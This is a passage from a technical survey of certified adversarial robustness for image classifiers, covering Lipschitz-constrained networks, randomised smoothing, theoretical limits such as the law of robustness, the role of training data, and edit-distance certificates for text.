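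Even AOL's lead is uncertain, because the published figures for SLL's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 differ. Hu, Leino and colleagues list 51.3%, while the later papers list 47.1%. LipNeXt reaches 55.8% with generated images.

### Why generated images help

The generated CIFAR-10 images come from diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by removing noise. Altstidl and colleagues used images from a model trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set, so they added no outside photographs. Generated images made up 70% of the training images in each epoch.

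Generated images improved certified accuracy more with longer training. After 200 epochs, a large LOT network had a certified accuracy at radius 36/255 of 67.6% with generated images and 64.5% without them. After 600 epochs, the figures were 69.1% and 64.4%.

Altstidl and colleagues found that networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy gained the most from generated images, which suggests that the extra images reduce overfitting. Results for SortNet support this. Removing dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, lowered its certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% when it was trained without generated images, but raised it slightly when it was trained with them.

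Hu, Leino and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation. They think Lipschitz-constrained networks underfit and waste capacity on unusual images and images close to the decision boundary. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network can use more of its capacity to learn a robust boundary. In their experiments, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 69.2% with real images only, 75.4% with generated images only and 78.1% with three generated images for each real one.

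This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how easy the images are, because the generated set was also much larger than the 50,000 real images. Each explanation could be right for different networks. LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 without generated images look like overfitting, because going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.6 points.

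Adding generated training images eventually brings little gain. The large LOT network scored 68.9% with one million generated images and 69.0% with ten million. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, but that can't hold for very large generated sets.

### Larger networks

Increasing model size alone did little to improve certified accuracy in earlier designs. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, CPL with 236 million parameters did no better than LOT with 18 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% certified accuracy, while a LipNeXt with 64 million reached 32.0%.

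LipNeXt's certified accuracy rises steadily with size when the model has enough data. Hu and colleagues varied its width (the number of channels) and depth on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters in that range added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off.

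Adding layers helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but was 26.9% with 64 and 26.8% with 128. For a fixed total of one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best. On the full ImageNet, doubling the parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by 1.3 percentage points.

### Randomised smoothing on ImageNet

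Randomised smoothing can make almost any classifier certifiable. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and predicts the most common label. Suppose the true probabilities of the two most common labels under this noise are p₁ and p₂. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

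Brau and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is. The smoothness comes from averaging over noisy inputs, so the network needs no weight constraints and can be an existing, highly accurate model.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model to remove the noise added to each image, then passed the result to an existing classifier. This achieved 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt achieves 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large.

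*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) introduced rRCM, which trains a single network to recognise noisy images without a separate denoising step. It compared rRCM with other smoothing methods on 500 ImageNet images. The table also includes LipNeXt's result, which was measured on different hardware and test images.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Time per image |
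|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2B | Not reported | 22.4% | Not reported | One forward pass |
| Smoothing, trained on noisy images | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 1 min 20 s |
| Smoothing with diffusion denoising | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| rRCM, 10,000 noisy copies | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| Deeper rRCM | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

With 500 images, the standard error is about two points, so small differences between smoothing methods could be due to chance. The gap of almost 29 points between the deeper rRCM and LipNeXt at a radius of 1 is far too large for that. The diffusion denoising result at a radius of 0.5 is below Carlini and colleagues' 71%, probably because it used a smaller classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports 39.4% at a radius of 2 after adjusting 1% of an existing classifier's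 parameters.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1, LiResNet++ certified 35.1% with generated images, compared with 39.8% for the best smoothing method that Hu, Leino and colleagues listed. At a radius of 0.25, the figures were 69.5% and 79.3%.

Raising σ also allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the clean accuracy of a diffusion-based ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 56.0%. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.5 the maximum is 1.6, so certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 11.2% at a radius of 1.5 to zero at 1.75. The paper's method chooses σ separately for each image and uses a second smoothed network to certify that the choice doesn't change for nearby images.

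The main disadvantage of smoothing is how much computation it needs. At 1 minute 41 seconds per image, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take one GPU about 58 days. Even rRCM's 6 seconds is too slow for many real-time uses, whereas a Lipschitz-constrained network produces its prediction and certificate in one pass.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network, and reports that this makes certification nearly ten times faster. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly high, falling only from 84.3% to 76.1% as the ℓ1 radius grows from 0.5 to 3, while the best earlier method falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. A linear approximation can be wrong away from the image, so these certificates may be less reliable than those from sampling.

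At the usual settings, each certificate obtained by sampling has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and say that higher confidence would require many more samples. But for the clearest predictions, where every noisy copy gets the same label, the number of copies only needs to double to reduce the failure probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius. A Lipschitz certificate has no such failure probability, provided that the computed bound is valid and rounding errors don't undermine it.

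## What smoothness costs and what it leaves unprotected

Networks trained to be smooth usually lose clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt model trained without generated images labels 85.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while Finlay and Oberman's undefended network reached 95.6%. The classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both smooth and accurate, but such a classifier is hard to learn from a limited number of images. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would guarantee protection only against changes that are small in the chosen norm.

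### The distance between classes

A classifier can withstand every perturbation of size up to ε around two images from different classes only if the images are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the balls of radius ε around them overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images from different classes in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

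| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to another class's training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget, once a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images are left out.

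Yang and colleagues then construct a robust classifier. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. The score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. An unperturbed image scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

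Huster and colleagues had made a similar argument for other norms. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A smooth classifier could therefore certify those images at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the common budget of 36/255.

However, the construction requires every image in each class, including those seen only after training. Using just the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the table doesn't show how close a new image is to training images of its own class. Huster and colleagues expected their version to generalise poorly. These results prove that a good classifier exists but don't provide a way to find it.

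The argument also fails if the classes overlap. Tsipras and colleagues had used such a case to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose one feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each of 1,000 others averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the 1,000 weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 0.2 can reverse all their averages, which cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. Relying on the first feature alone is safer but limits accuracy to 95%.

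Yang and colleagues reply that this conflict arises only when the classes overlap and the budget is at least the distance between the two averages, whereas the image datasets have clear gaps between classes and much smaller budgets. This is a good reply for these benchmarks, but it would be weaker for a task with ambiguous inputs, such as blurred photographs that could show either of two animals.

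### A 1-Lipschitz network can have any decision boundary

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that a Lipschitz limit need not make networks worse at classification. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, and therefore the same accuracy and true robustness. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which shows that a network under this constraint can still memorise a training set.

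Rescaling a network's outputs to make it 1-Lipschitz doesn't enlarge its certificates, because the margin shrinks by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant. For example, a network with a margin of 5 and a constant of 10,000 becomes a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.0005. Limiting the constant to 1 therefore doesn't restrict where the decision boundary can go, but useful certificates require the boundary to stay far from the images.

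The loss determines how training balances clean accuracy against certified robustness. Béthune and colleagues vary its multiplier τ, which Lébé and colleagues later used for object detection. With a large τ, which favours clean accuracy, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certificate, counting certificates for wrong predictions as negative.

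Maximising that average can produce a poor classifier even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose positive examples lie on a line at 0 and 2, negative ones lie at 1 and 3, and 60% of each class is at its outer point (0 or 3). A 1-Lipschitz score can classify every point correctly with a radius of 0.5. But a score that falls steadily from left to right has a higher average certificate, 0.7, because it gives the outer points large margins. That score misclassifies at least 20% of the examples, wherever it crosses zero.

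In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) designed a 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 with another. The constraint on the architecture therefore accounts for little of the lost accuracy, much less than training for large margins does.

### Limits that come from the bounding method

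Some ways of enforcing a Lipschitz bound do restrict the network. Huster and colleagues studied ReLU networks whose layers' ℓ∞ norms multiply to k. They proved that along any straight line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most 2k when distance along the line is measured in ℓ∞.

For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and ten turning points has a total of 22, so k must be at least 11. The zigzag's certificates would then be at least 11 times smaller than its true constant allows. A decision boundary that winds between many small groups of images may need a score with many such turns.

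Their short argument for extending this result to spectral norms fails because it assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. A column of two 1s is a counterexample, with a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Anil and colleagues later proved a related limit for ReLU networks with bounded spectral norms. The central example in both results is |x|, but it doesn't limit GroupSort, which represents |x| exactly.

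Changing the activation isn't always enough in ℓ∞. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied networks in which the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most 1 and each activation acts on one value at a time. If inputs contain only zeros and ones, any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞, so a certified radius of 0.5 is always possible in principle. But for some simple tasks with d-dimensional inputs of this kind, these networks can't certify a radius above 1/(2d).

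Logical OR, which is 1 if any input is 1, shows why. Start from all zeros and switch on one input at a time:

1. Switching on input i changes a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by the size of its weight for that input. Added up over all d inputs, these changes come to at most 1.
2. An activation with a slope of at most 1 can't increase any of the changes. The next layer combines them with weights that again add up to at most 1, so the total for each of its neurons is also at most 1.
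3. The same is true of both output logits, so the total change in the gap between them is at most 2. For at least one input, the gap changes by no more than 2/d.
4. That change must take the gap from favouring "no" to favouring "yes", so one of the two margins is at most 1/d. In ℓ∞, the certified radius is half the margin, or 1/(2d).

For MNIST's 784 pixels, the limit would be 0.0006. Classifying real digits is not an OR problem, but Zhang and colleagues argue that detecting whether any of several features is present is a basic part of classification.

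The maximum of all the inputs solves the OR problem because it is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and goes from 0 to 1 when any input is switched on. Networks that sort values, or measure the largest distance between their inputs and a stored pattern, can compute this maximum. MaxMin networks compare only two values at a time, so they need many layers. For 3,072 inputs, Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that they need more than 12 layers, however wide they are.

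SortNet sorts all the values in a layer and takes a weighted sum. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it reached a certified accuracy of 93.40%, while a shallow GroupSort network achieved almost nothing. The theory and the experiment both indicate that much of the earlier weakness in ℓ∞ came from layer design. But SortNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was only 40.39%, so greater expressive power did not close the gap between what is possible in principle and what training achieves.

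### The law of robustness

A different argument concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

The theorem makes three assumptions:

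- The labels contain noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than that noise should allow.
- The parameters have a limited size, and the network's output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average value at almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, as do mixtures of such distributions.

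Isoperimetry prevents a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L from being near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of these shares is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits n random labels of +1 and −1 is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, and one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

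For a Lipschitz constant near 1, the network therefore needs about nd parameters. On CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 images × 3,072 pixel values, or 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant d to be smaller than the number of pixel values, because natural images vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary arrays of pixels. They speculate that robust ImageNet models need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with the 10⁸ to 10⁹ in robustly trained networks at the time.

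The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, is below that range, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising with size. Results on CIFAR-10 give less support to the idea that size is the obstacle. CPL and SLL networks with 236 million parameters, more than even the 154 million estimate, both certified only about 65% of test images at 36/255. The law gives a necessary number of parameters, but having that many doesn't ensure that training finds a robust network or that its robustness carries over to new images.

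*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a weaker lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, of order √(n/p), for any distribution of bounded inputs. About n parameters might therefore be enough for a smooth fit on some datasets. Bubeck and Sellke's stronger limit still holds for isoperimetric data, so the ImageNet estimate depends heavily on whether photographs are isoperimetric.

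Wu and colleagues also prove a limit of the order of n^(1/d) for a model of any size. They conclude that very large datasets make smooth fitting harder and suggest that using less training data may sometimes help. As the number of noisy examples in the same space grows, they lie closer together, so a function that fits all of them has to be steeper. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this effect is not a good reason to discard images. It should be negligible unless the images vary in very few dimensions.

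Both laws apply only when the network fits label noise, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the conclusion. Their law also concerns the network's steepest slope, whereas input-gradient regularisation penalises an average. A network can fit noisy labels with an extremely small average squared gradient, so the law doesn't show that this penalty requires a larger network. Their main theorem uses squared error, though they also have a version for other losses.

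Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derive a simple connection for squared error. Let σ² be the part of the error that no model can avoid, T the clean training error and ρ the attack budget. The robust test error exceeds the robust training error by at least

σ² − (√T + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, T = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. A smooth network that fits noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. But the unavoidable error σ² affects every model, so the formula doesn't show that smoothness itself makes test performance worse.

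### Robust classification needs more data

The gap between training and test images is also large in practice. Yang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. The last column gives the steepest slope that a search found near each test image, averaged over the images, with input changes measured in ℓ∞ and output changes in ℓ1. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.

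| Training | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
| LLR | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

The adversarially trained network is robust on 93% of the training images but on only 44% of the test images, so it has enough capacity to be robust, but its robustness fails to generalise. The gradient-penalised network is almost as smooth but is not robust on most of its training images, which suggests its margins are too small. The LLR and gradient-penalty results are much worse than those their developers reported, so this table is not a fair ranking of the methods.

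Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised TRADES's robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% without reducing clean accuracy. It did not help adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues infer from the improvement that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods. That seems right for part of the lost accuracy, but even with dropout, clean accuracy stayed about nine points below that of ordinary training.

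Prach and Lampert argue that the main shortage is data. They prove that for any number of training examples, there are tasks where an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists but can't be learned. The task they construct for 50,000 examples has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 4.2 million combinations. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

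A classifier that uses only the last feature is always correct, but an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny change. A robust classifier has to apply the rule for the other 22 features. The training set covers at most 1.2% of their combinations, and for the rest no learning method can do better than guessing on average. Robust accuracy is therefore below 51%.

An arbitrary rule is a worst case, since real images have regularities that make learning from examples possible. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for similar features in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which divides the data into perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on images reduced to some of the 3,072 components:

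- Without the 512 strongest components, the images retained about 2% of their variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy.
- The weakest 1,024 components contained 0.02% of the variance and still allowed about 39% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing.
- The strongest 16 components contained 72% of the variance. A 1-Lipschitz network certified 97% of the training images from these alone, but an ordinary network reached only about 43% test accuracy.

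When the images contained only the strongest 16 components and all those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy and a robust one only 35%. CIFAR-10 therefore contains weak signals that help ordinary networks generalise but are too small for a robust network to use. Smoothness puts a network at a disadvantage on a fixed set of images because it leaves fewer signals to learn from.

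More training images reduce this loss of accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation equal. Certified accuracy rose by about five points each time the number of images doubled, while increasing only the computation helped much less. They could also certify their networks' predictions on almost every training image at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but results on test images were much worse.

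Huster and colleagues found the opposite in 2018. Their certificates were about as poor on training images as on test images, which they attributed to underfitting. They used small ReLU networks and a penalty on the product of norms, while Prach and Lampert used MaxMin and much longer training. Better layers seem to have resolved the underfitting and made the shortage of data apparent.

Theory gives little indication of how many images would be enough. Béthune and colleagues prove that a finite number is sufficient for 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin, regardless of network size. But their upper bound on the complexity to be learned grows as (3/m)ᵈ, where m is the margin and d the number of inputs. With a margin of 0.141 and 3,072 inputs, this factor has more than 4,000 digits. Real images must be far easier to learn than that, because existing networks do generalise to some extent.

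### Larger images

More pixels give an attacker more values to change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that an untrained network's sensitivity to a fixed ℓ∞ budget grows with the square root of the number of input values, so going from CIFAR-10's 3,072 values to ImageNet's 150,528 makes such a network about seven times as sensitive.

The ℓ2 norm of a unit's random initial weights stays near 1 as its number of inputs, d, grows, so a fixed ℓ2 budget doesn't become more harmful in this way. If the budget grows with the image to allow the same average change per pixel, the factor of √d returns.

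Training could weaken this dependence, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still found it afterwards, and they cite work from 2019 that also found robustness harder to achieve in higher dimensions. Higher resolution doesn't always make a task less robust, though. If an image is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of copies, a network can average each block and classify the result as before. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε still changes each average by at most ε, so the network is as robust to ℓ∞ perturbations as before, and its ℓ2 radius doubles.

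Randomly initialised networks don't average neighbouring pixels in this way, and ordinary training does little to make them. High resolution is therefore a risk for standard networks, but not a fundamental barrier to robustness. The number of pixels can also be a poor measure of a dataset's complexity. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, though they are unsure how well such estimates apply to their theory.

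### Changes that a norm budget omits

A certificate applies only to the distance used to calculate it. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any distance between inputs, but nearly all the networks described so far use ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Many harmless-looking changes to an image are very large in both. The table gives examples for a 32 by 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1. The edge in the table is a vertical boundary between a black half and a white half.

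| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.031 | Up to 1.74 |
| Common certification budget of 36/255 | Up to 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Brightening every value by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Rotating the edge by 5 degrees about the centre | 1 | About 7 |
| Covering a 5 by 5 square with a patch | Up to 1 | Up to 8.7 |
| Moving the edge sideways by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |

Moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the change has an ℓ2 size of √96 = 9.8, almost 70 times the certification budget. A network might still recognise the shifted image, especially if its training included shifts and rotations, but a certificate at 36/255 does not guarantee this. The radius cannot be increased to 9.8, because more than 5% of CIFAR-10 images would then have an image of another class inside their certified ball.

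A patch is a more direct threat, because someone can put a sticker on a real object. In this example it covers only 2.4% of the pixels, but it can change them completely. Yang and colleagues warn that ℓp perturbations are only a small part of the possible attacks, and that good benchmark results may create a false sense of security in applications such as self-driving cars.

Robustness doesn't transfer reliably even between the two standard norms, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so a network's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of its resistance to another. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d, which turns 0.141 into 0.0025 on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255, or 0.031, guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031. Under attack, networks show some transfer beyond these guarantees. Finlay and Oberman's best ℓ∞-trained network was nearly as resistant to ℓ2 attacks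 as their network with a strong ℓ2 penalty. But the BCOP network that Liang and Huang tested, which limits ℓ2 sensitivity, kept only 8.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

Randomised smoothing has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that it can't provide useful ℓ∞ certificates for radii much larger than 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

A norm budget can also include changes that should alter the prediction. A few dark pixels can close the gaps in a 3 and turn it into an 8. A network certified over a ball that contains both digits must give one of them the wrong label. Making a network smoother is therefore useful only up to the distance at which the meaning of the image changes, which differs from image to image.

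### Text

Text needs a different measure of distance. A language model converts words or characters into vectors, and most small changes to those vectors don't correspond to any text, while changing one letter can replace a vector with a very different one. A more natural measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, "kitten" is three edits from "sitting".

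The Lipschitz argument still works if there is a limit on how much each edit can change the score. For example, a binary classifier might give every run of three consecutive characters a value between −0.1 and 0.1 and use the sum as its score. A substitution affects at most three runs and changes each value by at most 0.2, so the score changes by at most 0.6. An insertion removes at most two runs and creates at most three, so the score changes by at most 0.5, and a deletion does the reverse. A score of 1.5 therefore keeps its sign after any two edits, and we can know this without testing every possible pair.

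In a deeper network, every layer has to pass on a similar limit, and inserting or deleting a character near the start of a text also shifts all the characters after it. The simple classifier avoids this problem because it adds up the values regardless of their positions, but a network that depends on exact positions could change its output completely after one insertion.

Edit distance also doesn't measure meaning. Changing "The drug is now safe" to "The drug is not safe" takes one edit, while replacing "film" with its synonym "movie" takes five. A certificate for two edits would require the same prediction for both statements about the drug, but it would not cover the change from "film" to "movie".
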